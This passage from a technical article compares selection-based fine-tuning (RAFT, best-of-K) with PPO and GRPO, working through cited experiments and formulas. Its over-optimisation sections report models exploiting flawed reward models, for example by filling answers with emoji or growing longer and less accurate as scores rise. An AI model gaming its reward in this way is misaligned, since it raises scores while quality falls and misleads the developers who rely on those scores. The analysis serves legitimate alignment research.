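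The choice of loss also affects the result. Supervised fine-tuning on winners minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_K \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which penalises a model heavily for missing any kind of winner but less heavily for leaving probability on poor answers. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind method that trains a model to match the best-of-$K$ distribution. The paper compares the supervised loss with the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_K)$, which averages over the trained model's own answers, and with an equal mix of the two. On news summarisation with $K = 8$, the model trained only on winners gave answers that ranked lower among the original model's answers than those from the other two trained models.

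Sessa and colleagues also tested repeated rounds. With a fixed target of best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16, the reward levelled off, earliest for the smallest $K$. When they instead used $K = 2$ or $K = 4$ and regularly updated the sampling model to the latest version, the reward kept rising. Those runs used the mixed loss, so they are better evidence for repeating rounds than for plain fine-tuning on winners.

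### Exact rejection sampling

Despite one of its names, rejection-sampling fine-tuning does not use rejection sampling in the statistician's sense. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, set out the difference. The exact procedure draws an answer from the starting model and accepts it with probability

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\alpha}\right)$$

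where $r_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the reward. The chance of drawing $y$ and then accepting it is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$. This is the RLHF optimum with $\alpha$ in the role of $\beta$, so the accepted answers are exact samples from the distribution that RLHF aims for.

In the knuckle-cracking example, the two answers are equally likely, and the harmless answer has the maximum reward, one point more than the arthritis answer. With $\alpha = 1$, the procedure always accepts the harmless answer and accepts the arthritis answer 37% of the time, which gives the same 2.7 to 1 ratio as the RLHF formula.

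The drawback is that the procedure can discard many answers. If a typical answer scores three points below the maximum and $\alpha = 0.5$, the procedure accepts about one such answer in 400. A developer also has to know $r_{\max}$. Best-of-$K$ doesn't need this limit and always keeps one answer in $K$, so the amount of sampling is predictable, but it doesn't account for how far the best answer outscores the others.

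Gulcehre and colleagues instead kept every answer that scored above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if a share $w$ of the model's answers passes, the divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and the win rate is $1 - w/2$. Keeping the top 30% therefore gives the same divergence as best-of-8, 1.20 nats, but a win rate of 85% instead of 89%. However, finding an answer that passes takes only 3.3 draws on average, rather than eight.

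### Best-of-K as RLHF with a transformed reward

Best-of-$K$ is itself an exact RLHF solution, for a different reward. The best-of-$K$ distribution above can be rewritten as

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) = K\,\pi(y \mid x)\,e^{(K-1)\log u(y)}$$

The RLHF optimum has the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so best-of-$K$ matches it if the reward is $\log u(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(K-1)$. Since $\log u$ rises whenever the original score rises, using it as the reward changes the spacing between answers but not their order. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prove this equivalence in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* and add that best-of-$K$ gives essentially the highest win rate possible for its KL divergence. At 1.20 nats, best-of-8 has a win rate of 88.89%, and the highest achievable is about 88.97%.

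The logarithm makes the transformed reward rise more slowly at higher percentiles. Moving from the 10th percentile to the 50th adds 1.61, while moving from the 50th to the 99th adds only 0.68. Best-of-$K$ therefore mostly steers a model away from bad answers, and Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the transformed reward harder to exploit than the raw score.

Measured on the raw score, the pressure toward high-scoring answers grows slowly with $K$. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-$K$ approximates the RLHF optimum for the original reward, with $1/\beta$ growing roughly as $\sqrt{2\log K}$. Repeated rounds add pressure faster. Under the softer selection rule of Ferbach and colleagues, $t$ rounds with very large $K$ are equivalent to RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$.

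With a scorer that marks answers only right or wrong, best-of-K selection and RLHF have exactly the same ideal result. Both shift probability from wrong answers to right ones and leave the relative probabilities within each group unchanged. In the birth-year example, best-of-8 gives the same distribution as RLHF with $\beta$ of about 0.44. If reinforcement learning beats selection with such a scorer, the advantage must therefore come from how the algorithm learns.

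### Over-optimisation

So far a higher score has counted as a better answer. A reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for quality, and strong enough selection can raise the score while quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect, with models from the GPT-3 series. Human ratings were too expensive, so a six-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised against the smaller ones with best-of-$K$ and with PPO. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the following curves fitted the gold reward:

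$$R_{\text{best-of-}K}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants that differ between the two curves and depend on the reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. The best-of-$K$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the best-of-$K$ peak is at 2.8 nats, or $K \approx 43$. A second perfect round at $K = 8$ would go past this peak.

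Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-$K$ curve from data up to $K = 1000$ and then confirmed it up to $K = 60{,}000$. Larger reward models and more training comparisons raised the curve's peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$K$, both to improve the model and to over-optimise it, so the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the smaller reward model's score, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

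For quality to fall, the scorer's errors have to be concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. Random error is not enough. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, so quality keeps rising. But suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a falsehood that the scorer ranks above everything else. The formula for the chance of finding a correct answer then gives the chance of selecting a false one, which is 8% at $K = 8$, 28% at $K = 32$ and 99% at $K = 512$. RAFT's stopping rule would not detect this, because it tracks the average score, which would still be rising.

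*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and related methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

Huang and colleagues proved that, with an imperfect scorer, best-of-$K$ gets worse once $K$ passes a critical value. In their experiments on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose with $K$ and then fell. Their alternative method penalises straying too far from the starting model and does not get worse as $K$ grows.

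Whether best-of-$K$ needs replacing depends on how performance is measured. Huang and colleagues measured average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured win rate and proved that best-of-$K$ is optimal by that measure if $K$ is well chosen. They also note that well-tuned best-of-$K$ mostly beat the more complicated alternative in Huang and colleagues' experiments, in either quality or the number of samples needed. Too large a $K$ still hurts win rate, and they propose a regularised variant that avoids this.

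How far to optimise depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from the number of human comparisons, $M$. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $D$ is the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

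where $q$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is again about choosing the best of several draws. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2qM$ are relevant, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. Even perfect knowledge of those answers is worth no more than picking the best of $2qM$ draws. So the useful amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of the data, and going further risks over-optimisation.

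Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on the number of comparisons, $M$, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, but the square root fit the larger reward models better. If the square-root law holds, doubling 300,000 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by less than 3%. The researchers chose among answers from a fixed model and did not fine-tune it on the winners, so we don't yet know whether the same limit applies to a model trained over many rounds.

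## The case for selection: lower cost and steadier training

The argument for selection is mostly practical. RAFT separates sampling, scoring and training, so a developer can generate all the answers with the language model, score them with the reward model, and then train, keeping only one model in memory at a time. Dong and colleagues conclude that anyone with enough memory to run SFT on a model can also run RAFT on it. PPO needs fresh answers and scores for every update, so its four models typically stay in memory together.

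Dong and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried a seven-billion-parameter reward model with PPO, which ran out of memory on their eight 48-gigabyte Nvidia A40 graphics processors (GPUs). They used a three-billion-parameter reward model for the comparison instead. They also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, which picked the preferred answer in 82% of held-out pairs, about six points more than the three-billion-parameter model. Only RAFT could use this larger model on the same machine. On a fixed budget, selection may therefore let a developer use a better reward model.

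A model can also train on answers written by a different model. Dong and colleagues trained the smaller, weaker GPT-Neo-2.7B on LLaMA-7B's best-scored answers. Its mean reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it trained on its own best-scored answers. A developer with several models to train could therefore sample and score answers once, then reuse the best ones for every model.

Selection also lets people inspect the training data before the model learns from it. In an early version of the RAFT experiment, the reward model mistakenly favoured answers with emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon used both throughout its answers. Dong and colleagues noticed because the variety of the selected answers dropped quickly, and they cleaned or deleted the affected answers. A developer who selects for factual precision could likewise catch the one-sentence biographies by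 checking the length of the selected answers. Developers can log PPO's answers too, but PPO has usually updated the model on them before anyone reads them.

### Settings and steadiness

RAFT has three main settings and an optional KL term. For PPO, Dong and colleagues kept most of their software library's defaults but still tried three KL coefficients, two learning rates and two options for the number of passes over each batch. Good values don't carry over reliably between projects. Dong and colleagues set PPO's clipping range to 0.2, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports a value of 10 for GRPO. According to the paper, a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and makes the model worse, while a high one may make training unstable.

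Developers who use selection also have to make choices, though more about the data than the algorithm. In *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning. There is no standard implementation, and developers publish little about which prompts they use, how they choose the reward model, or at what stage of training they apply the method.

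The best direct evidence on steadiness is the test with noisy rewards. The noise hardly affected RAFT, but it made PPO learn much more slowly and end with a lower true reward. Dong and colleagues explain that PPO uses every noisy score to train both the critic and the model.

Steady training doesn't protect against a scorer that is consistently wrong. Dong and colleagues also trained two weaker reward models, the smallest from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and judged quality with the three-billion-parameter one. With both RAFT and PPO, as the weak model's score rose, quality first improved and then fell. With the GPT-2 scorer, RAFT reached a much higher peak quality than PPO but then dropped considerably as training went on.

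### RAFT against PPO

In their main comparison, Dong and colleagues gave both methods the same starting model and reward model. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured average reward on 4,608 held-out prompts and perplexity on about 6,000 answers that people had preferred. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. A value of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A large rise during training suggests that the model is getting worse at ordinary language.

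| Model | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 0.772 | 3.781 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.156 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.469 |
| RAFT, $K = 8$ | 2.143 | 3.921 |
| RAFT, $K = 32$ | 2.294 | 4.031 |

Both RAFT runs in the table sampled at temperature 1.0. In the main comparison, RAFT with $K = 32$ had a higher reward than PPO with a coefficient of 0.1 (2.294 against 2.077) and a lower perplexity (4.031 against 4.156). Both methods had a higher average reward than the answers people preferred in the dataset, which averaged 1.873.

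GPT-4 and seven human evaluators then compared answers to 100 randomly chosen prompts. GPT-4 received each pair in both orders, and the humans did not know which model had produced which answer.

| RAFT ($K = 32$) against | Judge | RAFT better | PPO better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, coefficient 0.1 | GPT-4 | 65 | 32 | 3 |
| PPO, coefficient 0.1 | Humans | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| PPO, coefficient 0.05 | GPT-4 | 69 | 28 | 3 |
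| PPO, coefficient 0.05 | Humans | 44 | 32 | 24 |

Three of the four results clearly favour RAFT, but the human result against the second PPO model is weaker. If the evaluators had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 44 to 32 would occur about one time in five. RAFT's answers were also about 22% longer than those of the first PPO model, and judges often prefer longer answers, although GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length.

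RAFT was also faster. It took an average of 5 hours with $K = 8$, about 6 with $K = 16$ and about 7 with $K = 32$, over three runs each. The fastest PPO run took 8.7 hours.

### How fair the comparison was

PPO with full fine-tuning did not fit in memory, so Dong and colleagues trained it with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the network and train small matrices added to it. RAFT, by contrast, updated every parameter. The experiment shows what each method could do on eight A40 GPUs, which is useful to someone with that hardware. It is much less informative as a comparison of the algorithms, because the adapters may have limited the reward PPO could reach.

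The size of RAFT's lead also depends on which runs are compared. PPO with the weaker KL penalty scored 2.16, slightly more than RAFT's 2.143 at $K = 8$ and temperature 1.0. RAFT reached 2.18 to 2.20 at lower temperatures, so the two methods were roughly level at $K = 8$. With $K = 32$, RAFT led the better PPO run by 0.13 points, rather than the 0.22 in the headline comparison. The difference in perplexity depends less on the choice of runs, since even the $K = 32$ model had lower perplexity than both PPO models.

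The 8.7 hours come from another PPO run, with a KL coefficient of 0.01. The PPO models in the tables used stronger penalties and presumably took longer to train, but Dong and colleagues don't report those training times.

They would expect PPO to do as well as RAFT or better in one situation, when a model is already good and needs only a small adjustment. RAFT changes the model a good deal in its first round, and it offered the better balance of reward and perplexity only above a reward of about 1.85.

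The memory argument has also weakened since 2023, because PPO is no longer the usual alternative. GRPO has no critic. It also needs no reward model if an answer key supplies the scores, and no reference model if the developer leaves out the KL penalty. With neither loaded, memory holds only the model being trained and, usually, a copy of it for generating answers quickly.

### A second comparison with the opposite result

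*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared several ways of learning from preferences, again starting from LLaMA-7B after SFT. It measured how often judges preferred each trained model's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. One set of experiments used human preferences for both training and evaluation, and the other used language models to simulate human annotators.

| Method | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, simulated judges |
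|---|---|---|
| SFT (starting model) | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Expert iteration, one round | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Best-of-1024, no training | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |

Expert iteration here means one round of reward-ranked fine-tuning. It did worse than both PPO and best-of-$K$ (drawing many answers and showing the best one) with human and simulated judges. With human judges, best-of-$K$ raised the win rate by 6.4 points and fine-tuning on the winners by only 1.4, which is within the margin of error. With simulated judges, fine-tuning kept more than half of the gain from best-of-$K$. *AlpacaFarm* suggests, based on this gap, that a model doesn't easily absorb the benefit of best-of-$K$ and that more complex algorithms such as PPO may be worth using.

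This is a fair warning about a single round, but RAFT runs for ten or more, so the result contradicts the RAFT experiment less directly than it may seem to.

Selection was also slower than PPO. On one machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, sampling 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts took about four hours, and fine-tuning on the best-scored ones took less than one. PPO reached its best win rate in under two hours.

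Much of the disagreement probably comes from when each team stopped PPO. *AlpacaFarm* counted the time to the highest win rate, which came after 40 to 80 updates. With 512 answers per update, that is between 20,000 and 41,000 answers, compared with 320,000 for expert iteration. Dong and colleagues ran PPO until its reward stopped rising. The full PPO run in *AlpacaFarm* had 390 updates and at the same pace would have taken up to about ten hours, but the later updates raised the reward while the win rate fell. Whether PPO is slower than selection thus depends partly on whether the developer can tell when to stop. (RAFT could stop early as well, and Dong and colleagues recommend it.)

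Getting PPO to work well also took some effort. A common way of normalising its advantages made training unstable with small batches, and starting the critic from the reward model worked much better than starting it from the SFT model. Both findings support the complaint that PPO is delicate, even though it performed best in this study.

None of these win rates measures factual accuracy. When asked "Who made Berlin?", the SFT model replied that the German people did. The PPO model trained on simulated preferences wrote a long history that began with "the Tubal and Jabal tribes" in 2300 BC, and the one trained on human preferences called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. PPO training on human preferences increased the average answer length from 278 characters to 624 after 80 updates, and both kinds of judge preferred longer answers. *AlpacaFarm* acknowledges that it is unclear whether the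 training improved the models' knowledge or faithfulness.

### The cost of checking facts

Checking an answer claim by claim takes much longer than running a reward model on it. Chen and colleagues used VeriScore, which checks claims with language models and web search and originally took about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds by extracting and verifying claims in large batches and running the searches in parallel. The faster version ran on eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, spread over 32 Nvidia H100 GPUs, though the model being trained had only eight billion parameters.

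Their first training stage was one round of reward-ranked fine-tuning. The model wrote 10 answers to each of 3,000 prompts, and the answer with the highest factual precision became the target. That makes 30,000 answers to score. If the checker handles them one after another, the time is

$$30{,}000 \times 2\ \text{minutes} = 1{,}000\ \text{hours}, \qquad 30{,}000 \times 5\ \text{seconds} \approx 42\ \text{hours}$$

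The original checker would need about six weeks, and the faster one 42 hours on 32 GPUs. Even the faster checker would use about 1,300 GPU-hours, almost certainly far more than it takes to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter model once on 3,000 answers. With a scorer like this, scoring takes most of the compute used for selection.

Chen and colleagues used different amounts of hardware for the three training methods:

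| Method | GPUs for training | Answers to score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best of 10 | 8 | 30,000 |
| DPO | 16 | about 40,000 |
| GRPO | 32, plus 8 for generating answers | about 16,000 |

The last column is calculated from the number of prompts and the number of answers to each. GRPO used 72 GPUs at once, including 32 for the checker. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the runs took, so the table doesn't give the total compute. DPO and GRPO both started from the SFT model, so the compute they used is in addition to the first row. The SFT model used the least compute and was also the least precise of the three.

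Selection required more fact-checking than GRPO, which drew only four answers per prompt and went through its prompts once. But selection saves the GPU time that GRPO spends waiting for scores. GRPO can't update the model until the scores arrive, so with the original checker, 40 expensive GPUs would sit idle for most of the run. With selection, a developer can send all 30,000 answers to a slow checker in advance, split them among as many machines as are available, and store the scores. The stored scores can later provide pairs for DPO.

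This also makes human checking conceivable. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per answer for people to verify a long text. At that rate, checking all 30,000 answers would cost $120,000, but checking only the 3,000 selected by an automatic scorer would cost $12,000. Reinforcement learning has no similar point at which someone can review the whole training set.

Comparisons that time only the training step can exaggerate the savings. *Adaptive Time Series Reasoning via Segment Selection* (2026) reports 0.67 GPU-hours for SFT and 104 for reinforcement learning on one benchmark, about 155 times as many. But the SFT stage trained adapters with 16.5 million parameters, while reinforcement learning updated all four billion parameters of the model. Reinforcement learning also generates and scores answers during training, whereas reward-ranked fine-tuning does so before SFT, so timing only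 the SFT step leaves that work out.

### From substitute to companion

Large developers first used selection in place of reinforcement learning, and most recent pipelines with published details combine the two. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of Meta's chat model. Up to the fourth, Meta used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and after that it applied PPO to the model that selection had produced. According to Meta's reward models, which may be biased towards its own model, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT in helpfulness and harmlessness at around the third version, before Meta had used any PPO.

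Only the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for selection. Meta trained the smaller models on its best-scored answers, much as Dong and colleagues had done with GPT-Neo. PPO caused the kind of engineering trouble that proponents of selection warn about. Meta had split the model's weights across many GPUs for training, which made generating answers about 20 times slower until engineers gathered the weights on each machine before generation. Even then, one PPO update of the 70-billion-parameter model took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 updates took 18 to 37 hours.

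Selection also had problems. Each early version of Llama 2 trained only on answers from the version before it, and the third became worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports a considerable improvement but gives no figures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta chose a simpler procedure for Llama 3 because reinforcement learning algorithms tend to be "less stable and harder to scale". In each of six rounds, the latest model generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and Meta used a reward model to select the best. Meta fine-tuned on the selected answers along with other data, then ran DPO on human comparisons. It also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and gave better results. This is good evidence that a leading developer could do without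 PPO in 2024, but weaker evidence for selection alone, because DPO also learns from the worse answer in each pair.

The Llama 3 team took advantage of the separation between sampling and training. A specialist model wrote the answers to programming prompts. Better memory management more than doubled sampling speed. Engineers wrote rules to remove answers with too many emoji or exclamation marks, and limited the share of answers that contained stock apologies.

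They also found that selection brought no gain on tests of tool use, so they didn't use it for that. For programming, they at first kept only answers that a language-model judge gave a perfect score. Benchmark results got worse because this filter mostly removed answers to hard prompts. Results recovered after they revised the answers to the hardest prompts until those answers passed. A strict factuality threshold could do similar damage by removing most of the questions about obscure people.

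By 2024, smaller teams could use the method without writing their own code. *OpenRLHF* (2024), an open-source training library, included a version modelled on RAFT alongside its reinforcement learning algorithms.

Reasoning models then made reinforcement learning central again. DeepSeek trained R1 in four main stages: SFT on a small set of examples, reinforcement learning with GRPO, rejection sampling followed by SFT, and a second round of reinforcement learning. In the third stage, DeepSeek combined selected reasoning answers with other kinds of data to address the weaknesses of R1-Zero, an earlier model it had trained with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero was strong at mathematics and programming, but it mixed languages and did less well at writing and open-ended questions.

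According to Lambert, this dataset had about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used it to train the original base model, not the model that had just gone through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that creating the SFT data took about 5,000 GPU-hours. By comparison, training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours (512 GPUs for about 198 hours), and training R1 took about 41,000.

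We can't conclude that selection could have done the same work for 5,000 GPU-hours, because the answers came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, and one round of selection can make an answer at most $K$ times as likely as it was before. In this role, selection mainly filters the improved model's answers so that a fresh model can be trained on them. According to Lambert, Alibaba and Xiaomi have followed much the same recipe for some of their reasoning models.

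*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a Tencent model with the same arrangement, which interprets images and plans actions for robots. Tencent first trained it with GRPO, using 16 answers per question. That model then wrote four answers to each question in a much larger set. Tencent kept the correct answers whose reasoning a language-model critic judged sound, and favoured questions on which the kept answers agreed. This left about a million examples. Tencent fine-tuned the original pre-trained model on these and other data, then ran a second stage of reinforcement learning. According to the paper, Tencent added the fine-tuning stage because reinforcement learning sharpens reasoning but is an expensive way to extend it to many more questions.

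Chen and colleagues combined the methods for factual answers too, using selection first and then GRPO. GRPO could start without the selection stage, but they found that training was steadier and the answers were better when selection came first.

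## The case for reinforcement learning: learning from rejected answers

Supporters of full reinforcement learning object that a model trained only on its best-scored answers learns nothing from the rejected ones, which include nearly all the answers that show its mistakes. They add that the kept answers become outdated as the model changes, because its current mistakes may be different. With PPO and GRPO, the model also learns from poor answers, and new answers are continually drawn from the current model, which researchers call on-policy training.

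Training on selected answers can also be on-policy if the developer draws new answers from the model often enough. The experiments on mathematics suggest that fresh samples probably account for much of reinforcement learning's advantage. Training on rejected answers also helps, mainly by keeping the model's answers varied.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a developer asks "When was Mary Anning born?" and the model answers "1799", "1801", "1801" and "1811". A checker scores the right answer 1 and the others 0. RAFT gives the four answers training weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0. For GRPO, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are

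$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58 \ \text{(three times)}$$

Suppose each answer is a single token and the model could also have said "May 1799", which is equally correct. The table shows the effect of the negative weights on the first update, which changes each answer's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The learning rate scales all the changes equally, so only the pattern within each column matters.

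| Answer | Probability before | Times sampled | Change with RAFT | Change with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1799" | 20% | 1 | +0.80 | +1.73 |
| "May 1799" | 20% | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| "1801" | 40% | 2 | −0.40 | −1.15 |
| "1811" | 20% | 1 | −0.20 | −0.58 |

RAFT also lowers the probability of wrong answers, because probabilities have to sum to one. But it lowers every answer except the kept one in proportion to how likely it was, so "May 1799" loses the same fraction of its probability as "1811". GRPO lowers only the answers the checker rejected.

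If the developer repeated the draw many times, "May 1799" would be kept as often as "1799". With a right-or-wrong checker and fresh samples, the average RAFT update on a question points in the same direction as the average GRPO update, towards a higher total probability of a right answer. This is because adding the same constant to every answer's weight changes nothing on average, which is also why training on randomly chosen answers is useless. In this setting, using the rejected answers makes each update less noisy but doesn't change the average direction. Reducing the noise matters because it can do lasting damage.

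The damage is easiest to see when all four answers are right. A version of RAFT that keeps every correct answer trains on all four, which makes the wordings that happened to be sampled more likely. Over many rounds, the model can drift towards a few wordings by chance. GRPO's advantages are all zero in this case, so it doesn't change the model.

GRPO also gives more weight to questions that the model rarely gets right, because it divides by the standard deviation. Compared with training on every correct answer, GRPO with large groups makes a question with a 5% success rate count about 2.3 times as much relative to one with a 50% success rate.

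When all four answers are wrong, GRPO's advantages are again zero. RAFT also skips the question if it accepts only correct answers. Reinforce, an older and simpler algorithm, instead weights each answer by its raw reward. If a wrong answer scores −1, Reinforce lowers the probability of all four, and that probability moves to other answers the model is likely to give, such as "1798".

When the score is graded rather than right or wrong, GRPO promotes the best answer in a bad group, just as RAFT does. If four biographies have factual precisions of 10%, 10%, 10% and 12%, GRPO gives the first three an advantage of −0.58 and the last +1.73, the same values it would give if the last were right and the others wrong.

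### Selection with fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues compared these methods on mathematics. In each iteration they took 1,024 problems from a set of about 860,000, had the current model write four answers to each, and marked them with an answer key. They tuned each method separately. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
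|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Reinforce | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model, and RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO. Xiong and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. On the Llama model, GRPO led RAFT++ by 0.8 points.

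RAFT++ was ahead early in training, but its progress slowed at around iteration 100 and GRPO later overtook it. The slowdown followed a fall in entropy, which was much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO. Entropy is the average of $-\log \pi$ over the model's own outputs. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many outputs and zero when it always produces the same one. When entropy is low, the model writes four similar solutions to a problem, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too, and the model finds little new to learn from.

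Part of this can be fixed without rejected answers. Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit in RAFT++ from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower limit at 0.8. A token with a probability of 0.5 at sampling could then rise to 0.64, rather than 0.6, before clipping stopped training from raising it further. This lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more. On the Llama model, the change kept entropy steadier, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

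They also changed Reinforce piece by piece, on the Llama model only, to find out why GRPO beats it. Dropping the problems whose four answers were all wrong gave the largest improvement. Dropping only those whose four answers were all right did little, and dividing by the standard deviation added almost nothing. With both sets of problems dropped, Reinforce scored 28.5%, level with GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain over Reinforce therefore seems to come from leaving out problems on which every attempt failed. RAFT also leaves them out, since they have no correct answer to train on, so this can't be why GRPO overtakes RAFT++.

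### Training on wrong answers alone

Training a model only on its rejected answers tests more directly what those answers contribute. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 7,500 mathematics problems and drawing eight fresh answers to each. They trained one model only on its correct answers, which amounts to reward-ranked fine-tuning with frequent resampling, and another only on its wrong answers, by making them less likely. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved at least once in a given number of attempts.

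| Training | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% |

Training on correct answers produced most of the gain in first-attempt accuracy but made the model's answers less varied. With four or more attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training. Training on wrong answers raised first-attempt accuracy slightly more, and with 256 attempts per problem, the model solved no fewer problems than before training.

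A model can improve without seeing a correct answer. When an update lowers the probability of one token, the others rise in proportion to their current probabilities, so the model shifts toward its next most likely alternatives. If those are good, accuracy improves. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas training on correct answers keeps raising the probability of a solution that the model already gives reliably. Zhu and colleagues got the best overall results by training on both kinds of answer and giving the correct ones a tenth of the weight of the wrong ones. They recommend this when the starting model is already strong, as the Qwen models are at mathematics.

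Some wrong answers are probably more useful than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret, who found that near misses teach a model substantially more than random errors. The paper then trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) conclude that negative feedback is essential. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems, with eight answers to each, and tested them on five English-language mathematics benchmarks.

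| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO without clipping or ratios | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |

The smallest model's results support their conclusion. It scored 19.8% before training, and with RAFT its reward and answer length collapsed within 20 steps. The scoring rule may have contributed, because it gave 0.1 points for the right format and 1 for a correct answer. When all eight answers were wrong, RAFT could still choose a short, well-formatted one as its target. On the other two models, RAFT trailed GRPO by only 1.3 and 1.1 points, so "indispensable" seems too strong.

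Carrino and colleagues also found that GRPO did at least as well without clipping. This is consistent with the finding that RAFT++ needs clipping, because RAFT++ makes several updates on each batch of answers, and clipping only has an effect after the first update.

### When selection samples only once

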